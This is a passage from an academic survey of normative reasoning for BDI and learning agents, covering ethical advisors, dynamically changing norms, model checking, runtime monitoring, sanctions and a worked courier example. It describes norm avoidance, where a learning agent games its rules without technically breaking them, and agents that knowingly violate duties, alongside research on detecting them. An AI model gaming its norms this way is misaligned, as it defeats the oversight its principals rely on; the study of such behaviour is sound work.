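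For the fourth step, Liao and colleagues assume that the values rank in the order legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, health. They then consider two ways of extending this ranking from single values to sets:

```
democratic:  X is at least as good as Y if, for every value in Y,
             X contains a value that ranks at least as high

elitist:     X is at least as good as Y if Y contains some value
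             that no value in X ranks below
```

Under the democratic principle, {B, E} wins and the home alerts the police, because legality ranks above every value in the other set. Under the elitist principle, the sets tie, because both contain health, the lowest-ranked value, so each is at least as good as the other. With the same stakeholders' norms and the same ranking of values, only the democratic principle produces a decision.

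Because the ranking is complete, the democratic principle compares only the highest value in each set. Responsibility, privacy and autonomy together cannot outweigh legality, much as desires cannot outweigh obligations in a social BOID agent. Liao and colleagues say they do not want a system that always puts the law above the manufacturer's image. But when legality is ranked highest, a side that promotes it always wins against one that does not.

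The system can also use the arguments to explain its decision. It can give the observation and norms behind B, show why the attacks on B failed, and contrast the winning set with the rejected one. Together, these explain why the system chose one action over another, which is what people usually ask.

### Agreement before priority

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, drop the fixed ranking, since stakeholders may not agree on one. The new version looks for agreement in four stages and stops as soon as no dilemma remains:

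1. It works out what each stakeholder's norms recommend separately.
2. It puts all the arguments together, so that one stakeholder's argument can defeat another's.
3. It combines the norms, so that a single argument can use norms from several stakeholders.
4. It applies rules of its own about which stakeholder takes priority in the current context.

The third stage can produce conclusions that no stakeholder reached alone. In one example, a smart speaker picks up information about a serious threat to society. Under the manufacturer's norms, a company registered in Norway counts as doing business legally there. Under the law's norms, doing business legally in Norway requires compliance with the GDPR. The duty to comply follows only from combining the two, because the manufacturer's norms do not include the GDPR and the law's norms do not establish that this company does business legally.

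This new argument conflicts with another of the manufacturer's norms, which requires the speaker to collect data without permission when it detects a danger. The two arguments have equal priority and defeat each other, so combining norms can create a conflict as well as settle one.

The fourth stage might include a rule that the law overrides other stakeholders in a life-threatening situation. Stakeholders may disagree about whether a situation is life-threatening, and the system then has to settle that first. Liao and colleagues assume that somebody supplies these priority rules. The system uses them only after its other methods have failed, but someone still has to decide whose view prevails.

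Stakeholders also have to anticipate which situations are morally sensitive, because the agent acts on its ordinary reasoning if no norm matches the facts. Liao, Pardo and colleagues explain in an extended abstract of *The Jiminy Advisor* that designers do not resolve the dilemmas before deployment because the stakeholders may change during the agent's lifetime. Keeping each stakeholder's norms separate makes it possible to add or remove a stakeholder and to trace who supported each decision.

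The extended abstract also describes two ways to connect Jiminy to an agent. If the agent has no ethical reasoning of its own, Jiminy labels the agent's possible actions and works as an ethical governor. If the agent has an ethical reasoning component, Jiminy advises that component. In both roles Jiminy makes recommendations about a particular decision, so it is not a normative advisor in Mohajeri Parizi's sense.

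### Jiminy as a teacher

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward, and may learn to break a norm if that increases its reward. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, combines such an agent with Jiminy's method in a system called π-NoCCHIO. Advisors representing the stakeholders supervise the agent while it trains. They use arguments to determine whether a norm applies in the current context and whether the agent has violated it, and the agent learns from these judgements as well as from its reward.

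Combining explicit arguments with learning makes up for the weaknesses of each. Explicit arguments can be inspected, but reasoning from rules works poorly in large environments where the effects of an action are uncertain. Learning copes better there, but it is hard to tell what the agent has learned. Alcaraz's examples include bans on speeding and on stopping in the road, and the tests use simulated taxi environments.

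Jiminy needs people to write down the stakeholders' norms, the reasons that make a norm inapplicable, and any further reasons that bring it back into force. Alcaraz adds an algorithm that automatically extracts these arguments and the relationships between them, which would make the method practical for larger sets of norms.

Alcaraz also identifies a problem called norm avoidance, in which an agent evades its norms without violating them. For example, if the marketplace buyer may borrow only when it has no money, it could learn to spend all its money first so that the ban no longer applies when it wants a loan. A supervisor that checked only for violations would find none. A BDI agent with a fixed plan library would do this only if its existing plans allowed it, whereas a learning agent can discover the strategy itself. Alcaraz defines the problem formally and proposes a way to reduce it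 during training.

### Exceptions and changes of mind

One person's instructions can also conflict, because people add exceptions and change their minds. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives the example of Karli, who tells an AI agent not to share her medical records. After she marries, she says it may tell her husband about her prescriptions. Later, she says it must tell her children about her health conditions.

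The agent stores each instruction as a norm with a context, a behaviour, a time stamp and an evaluation, which can be "obligatory", "optional" or "impermissible". It treats both obligatory and optional behaviour as permitted. For sensitive matters such as medical records, it assumes that an action is forbidden unless it can find a permission that covers the action and that no prohibition defeats. The rule for defeat is:

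```
A prohibition F that applies to the action defeats a permission P if

   F covers everything that P covers, and F is newer than P
or F does not cover everything that P covers
```

The order of the instructions matters only if the prohibition is at least as broad as the permission. In that case, the newer one wins. Otherwise the prohibition wins wherever the two overlap. Olson and colleagues illustrate the possible conflicts with Karli's instructions:

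| Permission | Prohibition | What the agent may do | Does order matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her husband about her prescriptions | Do not share her medical records (earlier) | Tell her husband about her prescriptions | Yes |
| Tell her children about her health conditions | Do not share her medical records (later) | Share nothing | Yes |
| Share her medical records | Do not tell her husband about her prescriptions | Share her records, except her prescriptions with her husband | No |
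| Share her medical records | Do not upset her husband | Share her records unless this would upset him | No |

They prove that the rules produce these results in general, and that the agent can never conclude that an action is both permissible and impermissible. The method does not need to rewrite or delete old norms because it works out the current position from the full list each time.

The rules favour caution, which can produce results that Karli did not intend. If she tells the agent to keep her prescriptions from her husband and later says it may share all her medical records, the agent still withholds the prescriptions from him until she gives a permission that specifically includes him. If she repeats her general ban as a reminder, she cancels every exception she made earlier.

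Olson and colleagues suggest the opposite default for everyday actions such as walking or sitting. The agent may then do anything Karli has not prohibited, and only a later permission that falls within a prohibition's scope overrides that prohibition.

The agent applies the results by adding a check to its plans. Before executing a plan, it must prove that the person concerned would permit the action. The check works like an extra context condition in an AgentSpeak plan, and the agent runs it for each combination of information and recipient.

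Olson and colleagues tested the method with SocialBot, a dialogue agent that people can use through Microsoft Teams. Users tell it what they like, give it rules about sharing this information, and ask about other users. When Jan asks what Karli likes, SocialBot looks up Karli's preferences and then checks whether she would allow it to tell Jan. If not, it replies, "Sorry I can't say." If it has no preference on record, it replies, "I don't know." Because the replies differ, a refusal reveals that Karli has told SocialBot something.

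The experiment used 1,536 artificial dialogues. In each, a user stated two preferences and two rules, and a second user asked a question. In one dialogue, Plato says he likes juice and soda. He tells SocialBot not to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, and then says it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer in the dataset is a refusal, because neither rule fully covers the other and the prohibition takes precedence where they overlap.

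SocialBot gave the correct answer in all 1,536 cases. Olson and colleagues compare this with random guessing among five possible answers, which is a weak baseline for a program built to follow fixed rules. The score is good evidence that SocialBot interprets the test sentences and applies the rules as intended. But the researchers supplied the correct answers themselves, so the score does not show that the rules match what people mean. For example, some people in Plato's position might have meant the later remark about juice to include Socrates.

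The tests covered only one action, sharing preferences. The method also relies on background knowledge to detect when norms overlap, so if the agent did not know that prescriptions are part of a medical record, Karli's general ban would not protect them. The method handles only one person's norms at a time, so if Karli's medical records contained information about her husband, the agent could not weigh his wishes against hers.

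Finally, the norms can stop SocialBot from acting but, unlike the duties in the book sale, cannot prompt it to act. When Karli says that SocialBot must tell her children about her health conditions, it records only that it may. If the children never ask, it will never tell them, and it will not detect that it has failed to follow her instruction. Olson and colleagues deliberately gave norms this limited role.

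## What can be verified, and what compliance depends on

Olson and colleagues tested SocialBot on 1,536 dialogues, a small sample of the conversations it could have. Bremner and colleagues applied model checking to their robot's ethical layer. A model checker searches every possible run of a program, rather than a sample, for one that violates a stated property. It returns any such run it finds as a counterexample, and if it finishes the search without finding one, the property holds.

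### Model checking a BDI program

Dennis and others have built much of this work on MCAPL (Model Checking Agent Programming Languages), a published software framework with two main parts. The Agent Infrastructure Layer is a set of Java classes for building interpreters for BDI languages, and Agent Java Pathfinder (AJPF) is a model checker for programs written in those languages. One of the languages is Gwendolen, whose plans have a trigger, a condition and a body, as in AgentSpeak.

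Traditional model checkers check a simplified description of a system, which may differ from the real program. AJPF runs the program itself on a modified Java virtual machine, which goes back to each point where the run could have gone differently and tries the alternatives. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes that AJPF checks the same code the agent will run in operation. The check is done beforehand, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

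During the check, AJPF replaces the agent's sensors and supplies every combination of incoming information. Each new yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations, so ten facts give 1,024 combinations at every step. This growth, called state explosion, is why Bremner and colleagues needed days to check a choice among three tasks.

The programmer states properties in a temporal logic with added symbols for beliefs and actions:

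```
□ p     p is true now and at every later point
◇ p     p is true now or at some later point
B(p)    the agent believes p
D(a)    the agent has attempted action a
```

### An aircraft that picks the least unethical plan

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues proved in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016) that a BDI agent chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". They had developed the idea in ETHAN, a 2013 prototype for unmanned aircraft, which they describe in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*.

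ETHAN normally uses plans that follow the Rules of the Air. If none applies, or those that do have failed, it requests new plans from an external planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the agent's policy ranks those concerns by seriousness. The agent compares plans at the most serious level first and prefers the one with fewer violations there. If they tie, it compares them at the next level.

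In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A higher rank means a more serious violation:

| Route | Concerns it might violate |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with a person (3) |
| Continue | Collision with a manned aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left. Under this policy, no number of minor violations can outweigh a serious one. The agent also ignores the degree of each violation, so clipping another aircraft's wing counts the same as destroying the aircraft.

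For the proofs, Dennis and colleagues used a scenario in which another aircraft flies straight at the agent's own. The rules require the agent to turn right, but the intruder stays on a collision course. The planner then offers three plans:

| Plan | Concerns it might violate |
|---|---|
| Turn left | φ1: the rule to turn right (2) |
| Emergency landing | φ2: the rule to stay above 500 feet (2); φ3: collision with objects on the ground (3); φ4: collision with an aircraft (4) |
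| Return to base | φ4: collision with an aircraft (4) |

They let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment, so AJPF explored every order in which the plans could succeed or fail. They proved four properties, one for each concern:

```
□( B(concern(φ1)) → B(others_violate([φ1, φ2, φ3, φ4])) )
□( B(concern(φ2)) → B(others_violate([φ2, φ3, φ4])) )
□( B(concern(φ3)) → B(others_violate([φ3, φ4])) )
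□( B(concern(φ4)) → B(others_violate([φ4])) )
```

The last line means that if the chosen plan risks hitting an aircraft, every plan the agent has not yet tried carries that risk too. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer with 4 GB of memory. Dennis and colleagues left open how well the method would scale to larger problems.

These four properties do not fully establish that the agent picks the best plan. They would also hold for an agent that made an emergency landing when it could have returned to base, because both plans risk a collision with an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can close this gap.

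### Ethical rules that change with the context

ETHAN's policy assigns fixed ranks for each phase of flight. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) presents JUNO, a BDI agent whose ethical rules change with its situation, including when several contexts apply at once. JUNO uses HERA, a program that evaluates actions according to ethical theories. One version of JUNO uses a utilitarian reasoner, which adds up the value of an action's consequences, and another uses Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may be treated merely as a means to an end.

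Each context has a condition and a set of changes to a default model. At night, for example, being able to see loses its value and being awake gets a small negative value. On every cycle, the agent works out which contexts apply, makes the changes, uses HERA to determine which actions are permissible and picks one of them. To avoid conflicts, two contexts that can apply together must not give different values to the same outcome. The team left the handling of conflicting contexts to future work.

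JUNO runs a smart home and can turn on the lights, switch on a games console to quiet noisy children, or evacuate the house. If a parent wants to watch television, the utilitarian agent switches on the console. The Kantian agent refuses because that would use the children for the parent's benefit, but it agrees if the parent wants to wrap presents, since the children gain from those. The Kantian principle can only rule actions out. On a quiet evening it permits both evacuating the house and turning on a light, so the utilitarian reasoner makes the final choice.

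Residents may want to change these values, for instance if they become stricter about screen time. They could find out by trial and error how a change affects the console, but not how it affects the response to a fire. Dennis and colleagues therefore checked this property:

```
□( B(fire) → ◇ D(evacuate) )
```

AJPF tried every combination and order of the facts that determine the context, and proved the property for both agents. The paper gives no figures for the size or duration of the search. If a resident's change broke the property, the counterexample would show a situation in which the agent failed to evacuate the house.

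### What the proofs leave out

The fire property concerns the agent's beliefs and attempted actions. If the smoke detector fails during a fire, the agent never believes there is a fire, so the property still holds. It also holds if the agent gives the order to evacuate but the alarm makes no sound. The symbol ◇ sets no deadline, so an evacuation an hour later would satisfy the property. The property also allows the agent to evacuate the house repeatedly when there is no fire.

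A proof also takes the encoded norms as given. The printed program for ETHAN's brake failure ranks the concerns in the opposite order from the text, with 4 for damage to the agent's own aircraft and 1 for hitting a manned one. If the agent applied its stated rule to those numbers, it would continue into the manned aircraft. A proof that the agent always chooses the best plan according to its policy would still succeed. The planner's labels matter just as much, because if they omitted the person to the right of the runway, the agent could not take that person into account.

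Asking people for their values does not settle what a designer should prove. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that this is not enough to guarantee that a system is correct, partly because some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution. The JUNO team asks who is excluded when designers consult stakeholders, and acknowledges that the same techniques could encode unethical behaviour.

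Proofs can extend somewhat further towards the physical world. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) uses a Gwendolen agent as an independent emergency stop for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. An ordinary controller steers the robot, and the agent must stop it immediately on detecting an obstacle within 5 cm. A Java program turns the laser scanner's readings into the agent's belief that an obstacle is too close.

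Benjumea and colleagues proved with AJPF that the agent meets this requirement. They also verified the agent's connection to the robot in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and then tested the whole system in simulation and in a laboratory. The proofs do not cover the low-level processing of sensor data or the messages between components. The proofs also could not show that a fast robot needs more than 5 cm to stop, because the 5 cm distance is part of the requirement.

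### Testing advisors

Mohajeri Parizi checked his agents and advisors mainly by testing them, and proved only some parts of the framework correct, such as its basic method for reasoning about preferences. ASC2 turns agent scripts into programs that run on the Java virtual machine, so programmers can use ordinary software tools to test one agent or a whole system, measure how much of the code the tests cover, and rerun the tests after every change.

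To test the book buyer, a programmer could replace the shop and the advisor with simulated agents that send fixed messages. The simulated advisor might announce a duty to pay 5, and the buyer would pass if it then paid the shop 5. Because ASC2 agents decide deterministically, the programmer can usually reproduce a failed test, although messages may arrive in a different order.

Mohajeri Parizi acknowledges that tests are less exhaustive than formal methods and counts this as a limitation of the work. But he argues that tests generally run on the real system, while formal methods need a model of it. His agents are already models of people and organisations, and he thinks that modelling each agent again to prove it correct could be impractical. He still expects formal methods to benefit the framework, and mentions ongoing research on model checking the norms.

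The first argument is weaker against AJPF, which runs the agent's own code. However, ASC2 agents would be difficult to model check this way because they can process several events in parallel, while a Gwendolen agent works through its intentions in a repeating cycle. The model checker would probably have to consider every order in which the parallel steps could overlap, which would greatly increase the number of states.

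Tests can miss errors like the one caused by the forbidden offer in the book sale. The buyer receives a book priced below the minimum and never pays for it, because its advisor refused to record the sale. Tests with only lawful offers would pass. A model checker that could vary the price would find the error, but only if someone had specified that the buyer must eventually pay for every book it receives.

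### Monitoring a running system

Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, argues that checks before deployment are not enough for agents that learn new rules, or for systems that unfamiliar agents can join. Run-time verification checks a system's behaviour against a formal property while the system runs. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes it as a lightweight complement to model checking that is particularly useful for systems whose inner workings are hidden. The marketplace could therefore monitor a shop without access to its code.

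Costantini proposes that agents also monitor themselves. The designer specifies a sequence of past events that triggers a check, a property that should then hold, and, if needed, a repair. For example, after receiving a duty to pay, a buyer could check whether it had paid within a certain time and alert its owner if it had not. The agent interrupts its other work to make the check. Such a monitor would catch an unpaid debt whatever the cause, but only after the deadline had passed.

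*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) applies run-time verification to agents that run on language models. The evidence a monitor needs is spread across the model's outputs, tool use and exchanges with other agents, so the paper proposes a common interface that lets monitors using different formal languages observe the same run. It does not try to verify the model's reasoning.

### What each external design relies on

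A correct governor or advisor has no effect if nothing activates it or if the agent disregards the result. Designs differ in which component starts a check. In *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, by Alves, Dennis and Fisher, the ethical component is a separate agent that observes the road and sends recommendations to the agent driving the car, so the driving agent does not have to detect when it needs advice.

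| Design | What starts a check | What the result relies on | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkin's governor | The controller proposes an attack | Correct identification of the target and its surroundings | The governor permits or blocks the attack |
| Jason governor | The agent asks for advice | The reasoners' beliefs and rules | The agent performs the suggested action or chooses another |
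| Normative advisor | The agent reports an event | Complete reports that classify events correctly | The agent acts on the duty, ignores it or decides to violate it |
| Ethical agent for a car | The ethical agent perceives a situation | What the ethical agent perceives | The driving agent accepts, questions or dismisses the recommendation |

In one of Alves and colleagues' examples, the car has a green light but a pedestrian is hurrying across. Keeping the pedestrian safe has a utility of 10 and obeying the traffic rules 9, so the ethical agent recommends braking. If another car is close behind, the two options tie at 10, and the ethical agent asks the human driver to take over, who may have only a moment to react.

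The architecture was still a design, with plans to implement it in Gwendolen and verify it with AJPF. One planned check was whether a given recommendation from the ethical agent always leads to a situation in which a road user is safe. The proof would have to cover the driving agent as well, because that agent may dismiss the recommendation.

A veto reduces what a designer has to prove. If every command to the motors passes through a governor that works and has correct information, the controller cannot carry out a forbidden action, even if its reasoning is faulty. This is why Benjumea and colleagues could concentrate on the emergency stop and leave the navigation software unverified. However, a veto can only block actions, so it cannot make an agent fulfil an obligation that it neglects.

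With an advisor, the designer would have to verify the parent's response as well. For the book buyer, one suitable property is:

```
□( B(duty_to_pay(buyer, shop, 5)) → ◇ D(pay(shop, 5)) )
```

The buyer that plans to withhold money from sellers it distrusts would fail this check. The counterexample would show the buyer receiving the duty, selecting that plan and never paying. Model checking could thus expose an otherwise hard-to-see decision to violate a norm. To use AJPF, the programmer would first have to rewrite the buyer in a language that MCAPL supports.

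Mohajeri Parizi lists the ability to ignore notices and violate duties among the requirements for an agent that represents a member of society, so he does not treat the buyer's freedom as a defect. Compliance in such a system must come partly from how others respond.

### Enforcers and sanctions

Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, distinguish three sources of enforcement: a central authority, other agents acting as police, and the agent itself. They build on an earlier model that divides the work into five tasks:

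1. Detect an action that a norm regulates.
2. Decide whether it complied and which sanction, if any, is appropriate, taking past cases into account.
3. Apply the sanction.
4. Observe whether the sanctioned agent's behaviour improves.
5. Revise the norms or sanctions if they are not working.

A sanction can also be a reward for compliance. Yan and colleagues' language, NPL(s), keeps sanctions in rules of their own so that they can depend on circumstances. Their example, adapted here to the marketplace, looks like this:

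```
norm pay_on_time: accepted(B, S, P)
   -> obligation(B, true, paid(B, S, P), '30 minutes')
   if unfulfilled: late(B, P).

sanction-rule late(B, P): not emergency(B)
   -> sanction(B, fine(P)).

norm collect_fine: sanction(B, fine(P))
   -> obligation(authority, true, apply_fine(B, P), '5 minutes')
   if unfulfilled: replace.

sanction-rule replace
   -> sanction(authority, remove_from_system).
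```

When a buyer `B` accepts an offer, it has 30 minutes to pay. If it does not pay and has no emergency, the interpreter records a fine. This record has no effect until an agent acts on it, so the second norm obliges the market authority to collect the money within 5 minutes. If the authority fails, the last rule sanctions it with removal from the market. As in the original example, no norm obliges anyone to carry out the removal.

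The authority, like an advisor, depends on accurate reports. It also needs to be independent of the agents it supervises, because a buyer that kept its own record could delete its debts.

Fines change an agent's behaviour only if its reasoning takes them into account. Dennis and colleagues cite Turilli's argument that people who disregard ethical rules risk punishment, but machines are insensitive to punishment, so ethical rules for machines should block actions beforehand. This is true of the book buyer, whose plans contain no costs for violations, but not of Winikoff and colleagues' traveller, which compares the price of a ticket with the expected fine. A programmer would have to add such a comparison to the book buyer, or the authority would have to impose a sanction that works without one, such as telling shops to stop selling to it.

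## External and built-in norms compared on one task

Designers have tried these architectures on different tasks, from book sales to robots near radiation, so the results are hard to compare. This section compares the architectures on one invented task. A courier agent has 60 minutes to deliver a parcel. It drives for 25 minutes to a junction, where it can cross a river by a bridge or go around by the ring road. It would reach the customer at minute 45 by the bridge or at minute 75 by the ring road.

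At minute 20, the city bans delivery vehicles from the bridge. The courier could still drive across, but it would be fined 5. If it misses the deadline, its contract requires it to pay the customer 10. The results below come from working through each published design by hand.

Without any norms, the courier could look like this in Jason:

```
+!deliver(Parcel, Customer)
   <- drive(junction);
      !cross_river;
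      hand_over(Parcel, Customer).

@bridge
+!cross_river
   <- drive(bridge).

@ring_road
+!cross_river
   <- drive(ring_road).
```

By default, Jason picks the first applicable plan in the file, so this courier takes the bridge.

### Suppressing the plan

Under plan suppression, the method of Normative AgentSpeak(L), the city sends its notice to the courier, and the delivery needs no other message. The programmer has to run the courier on the extended interpreter but can leave the three plans as they are. At minute 20, the courier accepts the ban and the interpreter suppresses `bridge`. At minute 25, the courier reaches `!cross_river`, finds only `ring_road` available and takes it.

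The interpreter handles an obligation by adding a plan. For the compensation, the plan could be:

```
+late(Customer)
   <- pay(Customer, 10).
```

This plan runs only if the courier comes to believe that it is late, so the programmer must also make it check the time. If the payment fails, the intention fails too. The courier still believes that it was late, but it has no record that it owes anything.

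Other built-in designs remember more. ν-BDI, as Meneguzzi and colleagues describe it, keeps norms in the belief base in two forms. An abstract norm states the general rule and the conditions under which it begins and ends:

```
obliged:  pay(Customer, 10)
begins:   late(Customer)
ends:     paid(Customer, 10)
```

On every cycle, the agent looks for values that make the starting condition true and adds a specific norm for each one, such as an obligation to pay this customer. It removes that norm once the ending condition holds, so the courier would still have the obligation on record after a failed payment.

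### Asking a governor

With the Jason governor, the programmer adds a request for advice at the junction and moves the handover to the plan that runs when the answer arrives:

```
// courier
+!deliver(Parcel, Customer)
   <- +carrying(Parcel, Customer);
      drive(junction);
      !act(crossing).

+!perform(Road) : carrying(Parcel, Customer)
   <- drive(Road);
      hand_over(Parcel, Customer).

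// legal reasoner
+!suggest(ring_road, 3) : closed(bridge).
+!suggest(bridge, 1).

// punctuality reasoner
+!suggest(bridge, 2).
```

The city sends its notice to the legal reasoner, so the courier receives nothing at minute 20. At minute 25 the courier sends two requests, the reasoners send two suggestions, and the arbiter returns `ring_road`, which wins by 3 to 2. Including the city's notice, this takes six messages. The answer contains only an action, so the courier never learns that the bridge is closed. If the courier had asked before setting out, the answer would have been `bridge`, and nothing would have corrected that answer later.

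No agent sends a message at minute 60 or records the debt. The courier could query again after the handover, bringing the total to 11 messages. The legal reasoner could then suggest paying the customer, but only if it had its own record of the deadline and delivery time.

### Being told by an advisor

An advisor can receive observations from other agents as well as its parent, according to van Binsbergen and colleagues, so the city can notify it directly. The contract norms could include this event:

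```
Event deadline_passed
  Related to courier, customer, amount
  Creates duty_to_compensate()
    When Holds(duty_to_deliver(courier, customer))
```

If the courier still has a duty to deliver when the deadline passes, eFLINT adds a duty to compensate the customer.

The closure needs more work. eFLINT represents a prohibition as the absence of permission, so the ban disables the act of crossing the bridge. The sample advisor script reports only changes in duties, and the courier would not hear about it. A programmer could add a plan to the advisor for disabled acts, and a plan to the courier for the debt:

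```
// advisor
-enabled(Act) => #tell(Parent, forbidden(Act)).

// courier
+duty_to_compensate(Debtor, Customer, Amount) :
   Source == "CourierAdvisor" && Debtor == Self =>
   !pay(Customer, Amount).
```

The courier's `bridge` plan also needs a context condition that makes it inapplicable while crossing is forbidden. Otherwise the courier would believe that the bridge was closed and drive over it anyway. The messages are then:

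| Minute | To the advisor | To the courier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Courier reports the contract | Duty to deliver |
| 20 | City reports the closure | Crossing the bridge is forbidden |
| 60 | Clock reports that the deadline has passed | Duty to compensate |
| 61 | Courier reports paying 10 | Duty to compensate has ended |
| 75 | Courier reports the delivery | Duty to deliver has ended |

The courier exchanges more messages than in the other designs, but it learns of the closure five minutes before the junction and pays its debt while still on the ring road. If the payment failed, the duty would stay in the institutional state, but the advisor would not send a reminder because it reports only changes.

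### A closure after the junction

Suppose the city instead closes the bridge at minute 27, when the courier has left the junction and is driving towards the bridge. Suppression changes the plan library but does not stop a plan that is already running. The governor has already returned its decision. The advisor sends a notice, but the courier keeps driving unless the programmer has written a plan that interrupts the journey.

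Kampik and colleagues describe the general problem that a plan may comply with the norms at the start and stop complying partway through because the norms have changed. The agent then needs a way to check its method against the new norms or to obtain a new, compliant plan. An advisor helps the agent check its method but does not supply a new plan.

### How the designs compare

No published experiment appears to have tested built-in norms, a governor and an advisor on the same task. The table therefore combines what researchers have reported with inferences from the designs, which are marked with a dagger (†).

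| Criterion | Plan suppression | Jason governor | Normative advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort when norms change | Low if the norm concerns existing plans† | Rewrite the reasoner concerned† | Change the norms, and sometimes the parent's plans† |
| Several norm sources at once | No ranking between sources† | One reasoner per source, compared by weight or rank† | One advisor per source, but eFLINT cannot rank norms |
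| Memory of duties | Only as a plan or an intention† | None in the shared code | Kept until the duty ends |
| Delay and computing cost | No outside calls† | 2*n* + 1 messages per decision | Several seconds or more with large rule sets |
| Ability to choose violation | Only by refusing to accept the norm | Courier can disregard the answer | Courier's plans decide |
| Explanation | A record of changes to the library, if kept† | An action without reasons | A history of steps, but not of the rules applied |
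| Reuse across agents | Each agent needs the extended interpreter† | Shared code for any application, but one execution agent at a time | Works with almost any BDI framework |

Alcaraz points out that agents using plan suppression could violate norms only if they had a separate process for accepting or rejecting them. The courier would have to accept or reject the ban when it arrives at minute 20. Rejecting it would leave `bridge` available for every later delivery too, even if the courier had a good reason to cross only once.

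Published descriptions of eFLINT differ on how well it can explain its results. *Managing Administrative Law Cases using an Adaptable Model-driven Norm-enforcing Tool* (2025) says that the reasoner can explain step by step how it reached its current state. But van Binsbergen and colleagues say that neither implementation can report how a fact came to be true, which would require the sequence of rules and statements behind it. An advisor could therefore show that the duty to compensate appeared when the deadline passed, but not list the rules that connect the two. Governors can explain more than the Jason version, since the robot layer built by Bremner and colleagues logs the rules it used.

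The entries on reuse also depend on which built-in design is chosen. Meneguzzi and colleagues say programmers could add ν-BDI's algorithms to any BDI interpreter, but this still means modifying every agent's interpreter. By contrast, Mohajeri Parizi says the advisor method is simple enough to work with almost any BDI framework. A company could also give all its couriers the same norms from outside. Kampik and colleagues note that a change to explicit norms of this kind affects the entire population. A correct change saves work, but an encoding error would reach every courier.

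### Can one agent hold all the norms?

The advisor's designers argue that it is usually not feasible to put all the relevant norms, and the rules for resolving conflicts between them, inside one agent. In real systems, norms, actions and the actions' effects on different stakeholders interact in complex ways. Mohajeri Parizi adds that writing fixed policies directly into a system is the most efficient approach but the hardest to scale and maintain.

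The courier's three norms would fit easily inside the agent, so the argument for an external advisor depends on the number of norms. The Dutch data platform's rules are a more realistic case, and a programmer would struggle to keep them up to date inside every agent. With an advisor, the programmer changes them in one place, if all the agents load the same file.

The argument is weaker for conflicts between norms. Suppose the courier has one advisor for its contract and another for traffic rules. The first reports a duty to deliver by minute 60, and the second reports that the bridge is closed. These norms conflict only if the ring road takes too long, which neither advisor can detect because only the courier has information about driving times. Putting both sets of norms in one advisor would not settle the conflict either, because eFLINT, as Van Binsbergen and colleagues acknowledge, has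 no explicit way to set priorities between norms. An advisor can store norms and derive duties for the courier, but in the published version the courier still has to resolve the conflict.

A defender of the advisor could reply that conflict rules are much shorter than the norms themselves. If conflicts follow a few general patterns, the courier might need only one rule for choosing between being late and breaking a traffic ban, however many pages of traffic law its advisor held. Such a rule would not help with a conflict that nobody had anticipated, but a built-in design would have the same difficulty.

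### Does an unmodified reasoning cycle preserve autonomy?

The advisor leaves the agent's language and reasoning cycle unchanged, and its designers conclude that adding norms does not reduce the agent's autonomy. Meneguzzi and colleagues agree that earlier built-in designs, such as suppression, restrict autonomy more than the norms require. However, they still change the reasoning cycle, more carefully than those designs did, so that a ν-BDI agent can choose to violate a norm.

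An agent can have built-in norms without any change to its reasoning cycle. Winikoff and colleagues put norms inside an ordinary Jason agent, which can still knowingly travel without a ticket. An external governor that controls the motors, however, takes the final decision away from the agent. The agent keeps its autonomy when it makes the final decision, and a designer can arrange this with norms inside or outside it.

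A better argument for leaving the cycle alone is that a programmer who already understands Jason can predict how a new message will affect the courier more easily than the effect of a new interpreter. The difficulty of predicting a new interpreter's effect was one of the objections to BOID.

### Speed and delay

A built-in design needs no outside call, and the amount of computation is easy to estimate for a small agent. The courier has three plans of at most three steps each, and three norms apply to it, so annotating the plans takes at most 27 checks by the formula for ν-BDI. An advisor has to send a request to a server, wait for the server to derive every consequence, and then process the reply.

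The timings on the Dutch platform's rules compare eFLINT's two implementations with each other, not with built-in norms. A delay like the standard interpreter's 15 to 20 seconds would be harmless for the courier, which has five minutes before it reaches the junction. The same delay would be dangerous for Bremner and colleagues' robot, which reassesses its options about once a second. Designers of fast-moving systems can divide the work, as Dennis and Fisher propose, so that only the evidential reasoners have to assess the situation in real time.

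Moving the norms to an external advisor lets the reasoning run in parallel, so the courier can keep driving while its advisor works. The reasoning still takes computing resources, and a hundred couriers with their own advisors would need a hundred eFLINT servers. Sharing one advisor would save memory but could make the couriers queue for answers.

Built-in designs can also be slow if they reason about the effects of actions. Mohajeri Parizi tested several agent frameworks without norms and dropped 2APL, the language on which N-2APL is based, because it could not complete the benchmarks in a reasonable time. He attributes this to 2APL agents tracking the expected effects of their actions. The result comes from one implementation, but any design that relies on such predictions could have the same problem.

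### Weighing goals and norms together

Shams and colleagues argue that an agent can weigh its goals against its norms only if it has all the possible plans and can work out how its decision affects each plan as a whole. At the courier's junction, crossing the bridge incurs a penalty of 5 and taking the ring road breaks no norm, so an agent that compared only the next step would take the ring road. But the ring road makes the delivery late, which incurs a penalty of 10, so an agent that added up the penalties over the whole journey would cross the bridge.

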